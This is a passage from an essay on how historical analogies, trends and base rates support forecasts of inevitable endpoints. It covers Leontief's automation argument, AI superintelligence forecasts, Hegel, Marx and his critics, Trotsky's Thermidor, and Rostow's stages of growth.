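# Historical analogy in forecasts of inevitable technological and social change

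## What is a forecast of an inevitable endpoint?

An endpoint forecast is a claim that a society or a technology will reach a particular state, whatever route it takes. Karl Marx made such a forecast about communism, and later writers have made similar forecasts about worldwide liberal democracy, the full automation of work, and artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. Nobody can observe the future state, so forecasters usually look to the past for support. Some point to figures that have moved in one direction for a long time. Others argue by historical analogy, inferring that because two cases are alike in some respects, what happened in the earlier one will happen in the later one.

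Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, based an endpoint forecast about work on the history of the farm horse. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, he wrote that computers and robots were taking over mental tasks as engines had earlier taken over physical ones. He concluded that the role of humans as the most important factor of production (an input such as labour, land or machinery) was "bound to diminish", just as tractors had first diminished and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

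*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A comparison of workers to horses can therefore be good even if workers don't otherwise resemble horses. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) calls the case that supplies the inference the base or source, the case the inference is about the target, and the fact projected from one to the other a candidate inference. Leontief's source is the horse in agriculture, and his target is the worker in a computerised economy. The two cases share economic relations: an employer pays for the upkeep of an input, a machine can do the same job, the machine keeps improving, and the employer compares total costs and switches. The candidate inference is that workers, like horses, will lose their place in production.

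He argued that cutting wages could delay the replacement of workers by machines, just as cutting the oats ration could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. The delay would be temporary, because wages and rations can fall only so far, while machine efficiency can keep improving without limit. He also acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect, since horses could not vote and creative imagination seemed to him the one human faculty that machines could not replace.

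A more obvious rival source case was the effect of earlier machines on workers. By Leontief's own account, two centuries of mechanisation had enhanced the role of labour and raised real wages. Yet he wrote in 1982, in a passage that the Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes, "Past experience cannot serve as a reliable guide". He reasoned that earlier machines replaced muscle and left people to guide them, whereas computers were beginning to do the guiding. So he rejected one comparison with the past while relying on another, and he chose between them using a view about how machines displace labour, because history alone could not settle which to use.

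### Trends, laws, mechanisms and base rates

A trend is a direction of change over some observed period, and it may stop when its conditions change. For example, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) reports that the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then leveled off. In 1977 the normal week was still 41.8 hours, whereas a straight line through the first two figures would have put it at about 31.

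A law is a stronger claim than a trend because it specifies what happens whenever certain conditions hold. Writers sometimes simply call a trend a law. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and derived from this a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to human thought. But neither the record of past doublings nor the word "law" specifies the conditions under which doubling must continue. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace modern forecasts of runaway technological progress back to Adams.

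A mechanism is the chain of causes that produces an outcome. Knowing it can help a forecaster judge when a trend will stop. Leontief thought the working week had shortened because families took part of their rising earnings as leisure, and that it would probably have kept shortening if real wages had risen faster after the war. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, similarly distinguishes two common ways of forecasting AI. One extrapolates from past capabilities and how fast they have changed. The other reasons from first principles, for instance from the resources the human brain uses and the training data available for a task.

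Forecasters who know little about the mechanism often fall back on a base rate, the proportion of comparable past cases that ended in a given way. The set of cases they count is the reference class, and the answer can depend heavily on it. If the class is "waves of mechanisation since the steam engine", Leontief's own history gives a high base rate for rising demand for labour. If it is "inputs that a better machine came to replace", it includes the horse and the telephone operators Leontief described. A million long-distance calls had once required several thousand operators, and now required only a few dozen. Neither class is large, and a forecaster cannot tell from the base rates which one the computerised worker belongs to.

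### Possible, likely, inevitable

Endpoint forecasts differ in strength, though this is often unclear from their wording. The weakest claim is that the endpoint is possible, meaning that nothing known rules it out. A stronger claim is that it is likely. The strongest is that it is inevitable, meaning that no law, treaty or refusal could prevent it.

Claims that a technology is possible, likely or inevitable need different evidence. A prototype or an argument from physics can show that a machine is possible. To show that its widespread use is likely, a forecaster also needs evidence about costs, demand and the people who would build it, or else a defensible base rate. A claim that its use is strictly inevitable requires an argument that every course of action open to people leads to the same outcome. Inevitability is easily confused with great confidence that people will not choose otherwise,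 but that confidence is a prediction about what they will choose, and they could still choose differently.

Leontief moves from the weakest claim to nearly the strongest in two consecutive sentences. He writes that any worker who follows specific instructions "can, in principle, be replaced by a machine", and "that means" the human role is bound to diminish. The second claim does not follow from the first alone. His point about costs partly fills the gap: if machines improve without limit while wages cannot fall below some floor, machines will eventually cost less than workers. The inference is sound if the premise is true, but Leontief only asserts the premise, and the argument applies only to work that consists of following instructions. He also did not think that mass unemployment would come whatever anyone did. He had written in 1979 that human beings, unlike horses, can reason and vote,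 and he proposed shorter hours and income transfers to spread the remaining work and its rewards. He thought that market pressure on labour was inevitable, but that what happened to workers depended on politics.

Some writers openly defend the step from "possible" to "will happen". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human thinkers, would lead to human extinction. In a passage quoted in a *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, they say history shows that one relatively easy kind of forecast begins from seeing that the laws of physics allow something. That may be a fair rule of thumb for things that many people want and can afford. But as a claim about history, it is vulnerable to selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because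 they ended as the theory predicts. Inventions that were built are easier to list than most possible inventions that nobody built.

Fisher and Severini find both "likely" and "inevitable" claims among people who expect AI to transform society. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the "inevitable" claim in 1983, when he wrote of a coming "Singularity", a point at which accelerating technology would end human affairs as we know them. He considered its arrival more certain than the process that would bring it about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the weaker claim in 2009. He thought a "posthuman" future depended on current technological trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible, both of which he considered likely but not guaranteed.

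A forecast stated as a probability can still rely on the views of people who already consider the outcome certain. Bostrom later drew on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini object that belief in the Singularity was common among the people surveyed. About 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and only 31 per cent of those approached in the more recent survey replied. Fisher and Severini do not measure how much this shifted the estimates, so the size of the bias is unknown. Regardless, experts' expectations are weaker evidence than a record of how similar expectations turned out.

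By 1993 Vinge was arguing that the competitive advantage of superintelligence would be so great that people would stop at nothing to build it first. His forecast therefore depends on human choices. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, it may affect the outcome, because people who believe a race is coming may join it. Fisher and Severini conclude that if such AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

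### Dated and undated forecasts

Adams predicted that by 2025 at the latest, the pace of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". That year has passed and the pace is still finite, so on a plain reading he was wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, a forecast that readers will also be able to check.

Leontief gave no date, and neither do Yudkowsky and Soares. As I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* notes, they claim only that AI will eventually cross the threshold of superintelligence. If the endpoint arrives, it proves an undated forecast right, but its absence on any given date can't prove the forecast wrong, because it could still arrive later.

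A forecast of an inevitable endpoint can become less credible as time passes without the endpoint, provided that the forecaster says something about timing. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that an endpoint will come, and thinks that if it does, there is an even chance of its coming within fifty years. The forecaster then gives 45 per cent to "within fifty years", 45 per cent to "later" and 10 per cent to "never". If fifty years pass without the endpoint, only the last two possibilities remain, and the probability that it will ever come falls to 45/55, or about 82 per cent. A forecaster with no view on timing has nothing to update and can stay at 90 per cent indefinitely.

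Uncertainty about exactly when something will happen doesn't justify having no view about its timing. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but we can forecast that it will decay within an hour, because the chance that it survives that long is one in 2<sup>60</sup>, less than one in a billion billion.

A forecaster can also predict what should happen before the endpoint. Leontief, for example, expected labour's share of national income to come under pressure, and industries that had moved abroad for cheap labour to gradually return as they automated. But he also explained in advance why employment figures might not show the displacement of workers for a long time. He argued that the shift into service jobs would mask the effect of computers until services made up "60, 70, or even 90%" of output. This explanation is reasonable and may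 be correct, but it means that decades of healthy employment would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

### Predicting the endpoint without the path

Defenders of endpoint forecasts reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two examples from Yudkowsky and Soares. You can be nearly certain that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn. You can also know that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will be ten minutes later.

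The general point is correct, and the ice shows what makes it so. Put 20 grams of ice at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 60°C, in a sealed and insulated flask. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, and warming a gram of water by one degree takes about 4.18. The heat that the warm water loses must equal the heat that the ice gains, so the final temperature *T* satisfies

200 × 4.18 × (60 − *T*) = 20 × 334 + 20 × 4.18 × *T*,

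which gives a *T* of about 47°C. The calculation contains no molecular paths. It relies on a known law, the conservation of energy, and on a known equilibrium, a state in which the system stays once it has got there. The second law of thermodynamics supplies the direction: in an isolated flask, heat flows from the warmer part to the colder until the temperature is even. Almost every arrangement of the molecules that has the right total energy looks like lukewarm water, which is why the details of the route wash out.

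The endpoint also depends on conditions that the forecaster has to check. If the flask held 300 grams of ice instead of 20, the water would have only enough heat to melt about half of it, and the flask would settle at 0°C with ice still floating. If the flask were uninsulated and stood in a freezer, everything in it would freeze. "Ice melts in hot water" is a safe forecast because people know the quantities and the surroundings as well as the law.

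In chess, confidence that the stronger program will win comes from an excellent base rate rather than a law of nature. Programs have played a very large number of games under fixed rules and towards a fixed goal. A guest on PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* observed that as chess computers improve, their next move becomes harder to predict but the winner becomes easier to predict. The guest used this to suggest that some things about machines much smarter than people are predictable too. Nobody has built such machines before, as the guest acknowledged in the same answer, so there is no comparable record for them yet.

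To predict a society's endpoint as confidently as the melting of an ice cube, a forecaster would need to know a law that governs the society's development, or a state in which it comes to rest, and have some assurance that the necessary conditions hold. Marx thought he had found such a law. Scholars have long disputed whether history contains laws or equilibria of this kind, and the ice cube example is not evidence either way.

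### What an analogy is for

An analogy can serve three purposes in a forecast, and a single sentence can serve more than one. It can make a claim vivid, as Leontief's unemployed horses do. It can suggest a hypothesis. For example, the oats ration draws attention to the lowest wage people can live on, which an economist could study without considering horses. An analogy can also test a claim, if the past case could have contradicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* makes a related distinction between the heuristic role of analogies (generating ideas) and their justificatory role (supporting conclusions), but notes that the two are not entirely separable.

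Leontief used the example of horses to argue against the proposition that workers who lose their jobs in one industry will *necessarily* find employment in another. If that proposition rests on the claim that markets find a productive use for every displaced input, horses are a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. But horses can't establish Leontief's own forecast, because the fact that one input never found new work doesn't mean that another is bound to go the same way.

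## How did Hegel and Marx use past societies to argue about the future?

Leontief argued from a single past case, but Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) and Karl Marx (1818–1883) each argued from a sequence of societies, running from ancient Asia through Greece and Rome to modern Europe. Both thought the sequence had a direction. Hegel used it to explain how Europe had reached its present condition and declined to say what would come next, while Marx argued from it that capitalism would give way to common ownership.

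### Hegel's sequence of peoples

Hegel lectured on the philosophy of history in Berlin in the 1820s, and his student Eduard Gans published the lectures in 1837, after Hegel's death. In *Hegel's Philosophy of History* (1953 translation), Hegel defines world history as the progress of the consciousness of freedom and divides it by how many people each civilisation believed to be free. In his account, the "Oriental" world knew only that one person, the despot, is free. The Greeks and Romans, who kept slaves, knew that some people are free. The "Germanic" peoples learned through Christianity that everyone is free by virtue of being human.

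Spirit (*Geist*), roughly the human mind as it appears in a people's religion, law, art and thought, develops through this sequence. Each world-historical people works out one principle in all these areas. Once it understands that principle clearly, its work is complete, and it declines and another people takes over. Hegel holds that people acting from passion and private interest serve a purpose they don't know about.

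Hegel also distinguishes between discovering a principle and applying it. Slavery did not end when Europeans accepted Christianity, and governments did not suddenly become free or rational. Applying the principle to worldly affairs took centuries of effort, and Hegel thinks history consists largely of that effort.

Hegel did think evidence mattered. Elsewhere in the *Philosophy of History*, he writes that historians must establish from experience what is distinctive about a people. But he adds that they can pick out what is essential only if they already have the idea of freedom in mind, just as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had to know about ellipses before he could find them in the planets' orbits.

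Kepler had also tried circles, but he gave them up when his best circular model of Mars's orbit disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Hegel doesn't name any observation that would have made him give up freedom as the theme of history. He compares critics who cite exceptions to a general concept to someone who denies that a human being must have a brain because a malformed infant was born without one. An anatomist can dismiss that exception because millions of births show what a normal human body is like. There has been only one world history, so nobody can say in the same way which parts of it are abnormal.

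Hegel's choice of cases weakens the evidence further. He excludes prehistory and peoples without states. In *Geographical Basis of History* (reprinted 2020), a chapter of the same lectures, he dismisses sub-Saharan Africa and the native peoples of America in racist and false terms. He also says in that chapter that eastern Asia has no share in the general development of history, although his narrative opens with China. If readers accept these exclusions, the pattern will seem well supported, but only because Hegel has removed many of the societies that could have contradicted it.

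### Where Hegel stopped

In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel wrote that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, begins its flight only at dusk. He meant that philosophers can understand a form of life only once it has grown old, when it is too late to tell the world how it ought to be.

Hegel called America the land of the future, where the burden of world history would reveal itself in the ages ahead, perhaps in a contest between North and South America. He then set the subject aside because, he said, history deals with what has been and what is. In the translation Harris quotes in *the surprise of history*, he adds that prophecy is not his business.

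Before dropping the subject, Hegel made a more careful comparison than many forecasters do. He argued that North America could not yet be compared with Europe, because discontented people there could still move west and farm new land. The comparison would hold only once settlers had filled the continent and begun to crowd together in towns. He claimed that the French Revolution would not have happened if Germany's forests had still been standing. That claim is speculative, but Hegel states the condition his analogy depends on and explains why it matters.

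Hegel's history has an endpoint only in the sense that the series "one, some, all" has no further step once people recognise that everyone is free. He said in the lectures that Europe was "absolutely the end of history". The end is a principle that he thought Europeans had already reached. It doesn't imply that events will stop, and we can't use it to predict which states will rise or how long it will take to apply the principle elsewhere. In 1989 Francis Fukuyama turned Hegel's idea into a claim about the spread of liberal democracy. Hegel's argument also depends on measuring progress by how many people are free, and a series based on the treatment of animals, for example, would not have ended in his Europe.

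### Marx's mechanism

Marx began as a critic of Hegel's philosophy of law. He concluded that laws and political forms originate in the material conditions of life, rather than in a general development of the human mind. He summarised the resulting theory in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859).

In this theory, the productive forces are what people use to produce things, including tools, machines, skills and technical knowledge. The relations of production are relations of control over those forces, and their legal form is property. Together these relations form a society's economic structure, on which its legal and political institutions rest.

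Marx then describes how one kind of society replaces another. Property relations at first help the productive forces to develop, but at a certain stage they become "fetters" that hold those forces back. A period of social revolution begins, the economic structure changes, and law, politics and ideas sooner or later change with it. He lists four epochs, the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois (capitalist) modes of production, and says that the bourgeois epoch is the last one built on class conflict.

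Unlike Hegel's sequence, Marx's account includes a cause that people could look for. It also resembles a law, since Marx says that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. But he gives no independent measure of that room. A follower can therefore say that capitalism still had room to develop if it survives a crisis, or that it had none left if it falls. To test the claim, someone would have to estimate the limit beforehand.

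The list of epochs can't show that capitalism is the last class society either, since four in a row would, if anything, suggest a fifth. Marx expected the series to end because he thought capitalist industry creates the material conditions for a society without class conflict. The earlier epochs provide little evidence for or against that claim about capitalism.

### The expropriators expropriated

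Marx gives the forecast in full in chapter 32 of *Capital Volume One* (1867), where he draws an analogy between a change that had already happened, especially in England, and one he expected.

| | The earlier change | The change Marx expected |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses property | Peasants and artisans who own their land and tools | The few remaining large capitalists |
| Who takes it | A small number of emerging capitalists | The mass of the people |
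| How it happens | Mostly by force, over a long period | Competition concentrates ownership, and an organised working class then revolts |
| What results | Capitalist private property | Common possession of land and the means of production |

In Marx's forecast, larger capitalists ruin or absorb smaller ones, so ownership passes into fewer hands. Production meanwhile becomes more cooperative and scientific, and comes to depend on machinery that people can only use together. The workers' misery grows, but so do their numbers and organisation, because factories bring them together and discipline them. Eventually private ownership obstructs the production it once encouraged, and the workers take over. Marx expected this takeover to be much quicker and less violent than the earlier change, because the many would be dispossessing the few.

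The earlier change shows that a system of property can disappear, even one that its members regard as natural, which counts against the claim that private property is permanent. But it offers little support for the particular outcome Marx predicted. In the earlier case a rich and powerful minority took property from a scattered majority, while in the later one the majority would have to take it from the rich. A reader who projected the first pattern forwards would expect the powerful to go on accumulating property. Marx uses this contrast to argue that the second change will be easier, but it also makes the first a poor guide to whether the second will happen.

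Marx called the sequence a "negation of negation", a phrase from Hegel. Capitalist property negates the small producer's property, and common ownership then negates capitalist property and restores, on a higher level, the producer's hold on the means of production. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels quotes the philosopher Eugen Dühring's objection that Marx was using the formula to derive the future from the past. Engels replied that Marx had not meant the phrase to prove that the process was necessary. According to *Materialism, dialectics and science*, Marx applied the label only after showing from history that part of the process had already occurred.

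Marx said much the same about the chapter in a letter of 1877, writing that it offered no proof because it only summarised his earlier analysis of capitalist production. If he and Engels are right, the historical parallel only illustrates the forecast, which depends on whether capitalism concentrates ownership, impoverishes workers and organises them to revolt.

### Did every country have to follow England?

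Most of Marx's evidence about capitalism came from England. In the preface to the first edition of *Capital*, he warned German readers not to assume things were better at home, because his account applied to them too. He wrote of tendencies working "with iron necessity", and said that less developed countries could see their own future in more industrially developed ones. Read literally, this makes England the basis for predicting what will happen in every other country.

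Russian readers had a practical reason to ask whether Marx meant it. Village communes owned much of Russia's farmland and periodically redistributed it among their member families. If Russia had to repeat English history, the communes would have to break up and the peasants become wage labourers before socialism was possible. The populist writer Nikolai Mikhailovsky attributed such a theory to Marx in 1877.

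In his *Letter to Otechestvenniye Zapiski* (1877), a draft reply to the journal that had published Mikhailovsky's article, Marx says that his chapter on the origins of capitalism traced only the path taken in western Europe, and that Mikhailovsky had turned it into a theory of a general path that fate imposes on every people, whatever its circumstances. Marx accepted only the conditional claim that if Russia was trying to become capitalist, it would first have to turn many of its peasants into proletarians (people with nothing to sell but their labour), and that once it was capitalist it would be subject to capitalism's laws.

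Marx supported this with an example from ancient Rome. The Roman plebeians were originally free peasants who farmed their own land. They lost it while other people built up large estates and fortunes in money. Rome then had free people with nothing but their ability to work, and wealthy people who could have hired them. The same combination had led to capitalism in western Europe. But the Roman proletarians became an idle crowd instead of wage workers, and the economy that grew up beside them relied on slaves.

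In the terms used for Leontief's horses, Rome and early modern England share the relevant relations, but the obvious candidate inference from one to the other is false. Rome is a counterexample to any claim that capitalism always follows when peasants are dispossessed and large money fortunes exist. Marx concluded that one should study each development separately and then compare them to find what made the difference. He does not identify that difference in the letter, but the large supply of slaves is a plausible explanation, since it gave Roman landowners an alternative to paying wages.

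Marx's own forecast is vulnerable to the same reasoning. In the letter he denies that there is only one path into capitalism, but he stands by the claim that capitalist property can only become social property. If similar events in Rome and England led to such different results, similar conflicts between workers and capitalists could also end differently in England, Germany and the United States. To rule this out, he needed to show that capitalism makes these countries alike in every respect that affects the outcome, which the Roman example gives reason to doubt.

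Marx never posted the letter. Engels found it among Marx's papers, and it was first printed in 1886, three years after Marx's death. But in 1881 Marx did send a letter to the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich, who had asked him whether the commune was doomed. He answered that he had expressly limited the "historical inevitability" of the process to western Europe. There, one form of private property had replaced another, whereas Russian peasants would first have to turn common property into private property. His study of the question had persuaded him that the commune could become the basis of Russia's social regeneration if the pressures destroying it were removed.

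Scholars disagree about how much Marx's views had changed. Kevin Anderson, in *Marx on Communal Villages as Loci of Revolution*, describes three positions. Derek Sayer and Philip Corrigan think the late writings mostly clarify what Marx had meant all along, while Teodor Shanin and Haruki Wada see a break. Anderson follows Raya Dunayevskaya in finding both continuity and new ideas. He emphasizes the 1882 preface to the *Communist Manifesto*, which Marx and Engels both signed. They wrote that the commune might serve as the starting point for communism if a Russian revolution set off a workers' revolution in the West and the two complemented each other.

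Engels returned to the question in 1894, in an afterword reprinted as *Marx, Chernyshevsky, and Economic Stages in Russia*. He argued partly from a base rate. Germans, Celts, Indians and South Slavs had all held land communally, and nowhere had this developed into anything higher by itself. Russia differed only because its communes had survived into the age of modern industry. If a revolution succeeded in the West, he thought, Russian peasants could take over industrial technology without living through capitalism, but otherwise the commune had no prospect of leading to socialism.

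By then Engels doubted that enough of the commune would survive. Since the Crimean War, the Russian government had needed railways, which required domestic industry. Peasants owed redemption payments for their land and heavier taxes, and had fallen into debt to richer neighbours. Engels declined to say whether the commune could still play the part he and Marx had hoped for in 1882. His reasoning about Russia is impressive because he lets the answer depend on conditions and revises it when they change. But he shows no similar caution about the West. He treats a workers' revolution there as certain, and his whole forecast for Russia depends on it.

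### The figures of 1899

In Chapter 32 of *Capital*, Marx gave no date for the end of capitalism, but he described trends that should be visible before then, including a falling number of great capitalists and growing misery among workers. His forecast can therefore be tested earlier than many forecasts of an endpoint. In 1899 Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who had been close to Engels, checked these predictions against official statistics in *The Preconditions of Socialism*.

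Bernstein took his income figures largely from tax records. In 1854, in a Prussian population of 16.3 million, about 44,400 people had incomes above 1,000 thalers a year. Forty years later the population had roughly doubled to 33 million, and about 321,300 people had incomes above 3,000 marks, the equivalent sum. The well-off group had grown more than sevenfold, and its share of the population had risen from about 0.27 to 0.97 per cent. Bernstein acknowledged that food prices had risen and that Prussia had annexed some richer provinces in 1866, but he thought these could explain only part of the increase. He also pointed to companies with thousands of shareholders as evidence that the number of property owners was growing.

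He used the German censuses of 1882 and 1895 to show that small and medium-sized firms were not disappearing. Excluding people who worked alone, employment had grown by 24 per cent in firms of up to five people, 67 per cent in firms of six to ten, and 82 per cent in firms of eleven to fifty, while the population had grown by only about 13.5 per cent.

But employment in large firms, those with more than fifty people, had grown faster still, by 89 per cent. On the same census figures, the share of workers in the smallest firms fell from 45 to 36 per cent, while the share in the largest rose from 30 to 36 per cent. Bernstein was right that small firms were multiplying, but production was also becoming more concentrated, as his opponents argued. Marx had predicted both this concentration and a fall in the number of owners, and by 1899 the figures supported the first prediction much better than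 the second.

Karl Kautsky, the German party's leading theorist, defended Marx later that year. He argued that many small businesses survived only as dependants of large ones, and that shareholders with a few shares had no real control. He denied that Marx had ever held a theory of automatic collapse. He also said that misery could grow relative to the capitalists' wealth even while workers' living standards improved.

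The last reply makes the forecast easier to reconcile with rising wages, but it weakens the explanation of why workers would revolt. Workers who are getting poorer have an obvious reason to revolt, but those who are getting richer more slowly than their employers may either revolt or join a trade union and bargain for more. Bernstein expected and favoured gradual reform of this kind.

In *Social Reform or Revolution* (also 1899), Rosa Luxemburg argued that Marx's theory never required the number of small firms to fall steadily, because new ones constantly spring up in new branches of industry and large firms later absorb them. She also argued that joint-stock companies spread the ownership of shares while combining many small capitals into one large enterprise. These are reasonable points about how to read the statistics, but if new small firms can always replace the old ones, a census showing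 plenty of small firms is little evidence of whether capitalism is approaching its limit. Luxemburg also recognized that if capitalism was not heading for its own breakdown, socialism might still be desirable but would no longer be an objective necessity.

### Cohen's causal version

A general theory of how societies change can still hold when one forecast based on it fails. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's theory as an ordinary causal one, three decades after Karl Popper attacked Hegel and Marx as false prophets.

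Cohen began with an apparent circularity in the 1859 preface. Marx says that the productive forces explain the relations of production, but also that these relations can promote or hinder the growth of the forces. Cohen argued that this is a functional explanation, one that explains a thing by its beneficial effects. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. On Cohen's account, a society similarly has the property relations it has because, at its level of technology, they help the productive forces grow. The relations' effect on the forces is part of this explanation, so Marx's two claims are not circular.

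The explanation also depends on the claim that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. Cohen supports this claim with three premises: people are fairly rational, they live in scarcity, and they are intelligent enough to find better ways of producing things. They will therefore tend to adopt and keep improvements, and will eventually replace institutions that block them.

Jon Elster, another philosopher sympathetic to Marx, objected that Cohen had not identified a mechanism that works on societies as natural selection works on species. Natural selection explains how hollow bones could spread through a population of birds because they help with flying. But a form of property might be good for economic growth without anyone having the power or the motive to introduce it. Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing how it works,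 as naturalists did before Darwin. That is true, but the naturalists had a vast number of species to examine, while Marx had only a handful of transitions between types of society.

Cohen also clarified that calling socialism "inevitable" should mean that it would arrive because of what rational people could be expected to do, not regardless of what people did. This position is coherent, but it assumes that capitalism will at some point hold production back and that common ownership would then do better. No earlier transition can establish these premises, so someone could accept Cohen's entire account of the rise of capitalism and still reject either of them.

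### Trotsky and Thermidor

After the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917, Marxists looked for parallels in earlier revolutions. Thermidor troubled them most. On 27 July 1794, or 9 Thermidor in the revolutionary calendar, members of the French National Convention overthrew Maximilien Robespierre. The radical phase of the French Revolution ended, and more conservative politicians took over.

In the 1920s Leon Trotsky and others who opposed Joseph Stalin debated whether the Soviet Union was heading for a Thermidor of its own. Trotsky used the word for the first stage of a counter-revolution that would restore capitalism. The state still owned the factories and the land, so he concluded that Thermidor was a danger but had not yet happened. Some of his allies on the left thought it already had.

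In his February 1935 essay *The Workers' State, Thermidor and Bonapartism*, Trotsky admitted that the Thermidor analogy had obscured the question more than it had clarified it. He had misunderstood the French events. The men of Thermidor moved power from one group to another within the social order the revolution had created, without restoring feudalism or returning the land to its old owners. The Soviet equivalent would therefore be a transfer of power from the workers to a privileged bureaucracy, with state ownership left in place. By this standard, he dated the beginning of the Soviet Thermidor to 1924.

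Trotsky had thus spent years watching for the return of private capital as the sign of an event that, on his corrected account, was already under way. The facts about France that he needed were more than a century old, so he could have drawn the better parallel at the start. He drew it only when Stalin was firmly in power and everyone could see the outcome it described.

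## Did countries converge on the endpoints forecast in the twentieth century?

Marx told his German readers that England showed them their own future. In the twentieth century, several scholars made a similar inference from Western countries to the rest of the world. Walt Rostow did this for economic growth, Francis Fukuyama for political ideas, and Frank Notestein for birth and death rates. We can now compare all three forecasts with decades of statistics.

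### Rostow's take-off

Rostow was an American economic historian who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), which he subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, he divided economic history into five stages:

1. In a traditional society, limited technology keeps output per person low.
2. In the preconditions stage, farming becomes more productive and the country acquires banks, better transport and an effective national state.
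3. In the take-off, which lasts two or three decades, investment rises sharply and one or more manufacturing industries grow very quickly.
4. In the drive to maturity, which takes about forty years, modern techniques spread to the rest of the economy.
5. In the age of high mass consumption, ordinary families buy cars and household appliances.

Rostow drew mainly on Britain's history. He dated the country's take-off to 1783–1802 and thought cotton textiles had led it. He also proposed dates for a dozen other countries, from France (1830–1860) to India and China (both starting in 1952). The most recent dates were effectively forecasts, because nobody in 1960 could know whether growth in India or China would last.

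He defined the take-off partly by a number. Investment had to rise from 5 per cent of national income or less to more than 10 per cent. The reasoning behind this is simple. Suppose an economy needs 3.5 units of new capital to produce one more unit of output a year. Then

growth rate = investment share ÷ 3.5.

If the country invests 5 per cent of its income, output grows by about 1.4 per cent a year, and income per person does not rise if the population grows at the same rate. If it invests 10.5 per cent, output grows by 3 per cent. With population growth of 1 per cent, income per person then rises by about 2 per cent a year and doubles in 35 years. On these assumptions, roughly doubling the investment share takes the country from stagnation to sustained growth.

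Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income measurement, tested Rostow's claims about take-off against the available national accounts in a 1963 paper. He looked for a doubling of the investment share and a marked acceleration in output growth during the periods Rostow had called take-offs, and found no general support for either. He also complained that Rostow's descriptions of neighbouring stages overlapped, making it impossible to tell when a country had moved from one to the next.

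Later estimates confirm the problem for Britain, the model for Rostow's scheme. Nicholas Crafts's *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985) put investment at about 6 per cent of output in 1760, 8 per cent in 1801 and nearly 12 per cent in 1831. The share doubled, but over about seventy years, and most of the increase fell outside the two decades Rostow had picked out.

Rostow replied that the take-off was obscured in national totals but visible in leading industries such as cotton and railways. British cotton did grow very quickly, but almost any expanding economy has some fast-growing industry. This version of the theory is therefore much harder to refute than the original and predicts less.

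India was a more direct test of the forecast. Its investment share roughly doubled between the early 1950s and the late 1970s, as Rostow's theory required, but income per person grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year, and growth sped up after 1980. One weak point was the assumption of a fixed ratio between capital and output, because a country can invest heavily in factories that produce little.

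Nor did the world's incomes converge for most of the century. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) that income per person in the richest country was about 9 times that in the poorest in 1870, and about 45 times in 1990. The World Bank's *China 2030* found that only 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008. But Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian reported in 2021 that poorer countries had, on average, grown faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. Rostow was right that mass consumption could spread well beyond the West, but neither his timetable nor his investment threshold has proved accurate.

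In his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had given a reason to expect this. He called Marx's remark about England a half-truth. Britain industrialised without any industrial country ahead of it, whereas every later country could buy British machines and copy British methods but had to face British competition. Britain's industrialisation therefore changed the conditions from which later countries started.

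Gerschenkron argued that the later a country started, the more its industrialisation would differ from Britain's. A latecomer would grow more suddenly, build larger plants and concentrate more on heavy industry, while its consumers bore more of the cost. It would also find substitutes for things it lacked. British manufacturers had raised much of their capital from their own profits and from private lenders. In Germany, large banks supplied more of the capital, and in Russia, where banks were weak, the state raised it through taxation. If countries can find such substitutes, Rostow's preconditions are not strictly necessary.

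This pattern also rests on a handful of European cases, some of which historians have disputed. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 1996 that Gerschenkron had exaggerated the role of German banks. But Gerschenkron's more general objection to Rostow doesn't depend on the banks. Rostow treated his countries as repeated trials of one process, but they were not independent, because each successful industrialisation changed the circumstances of the next.

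### Fukuyama's end of history

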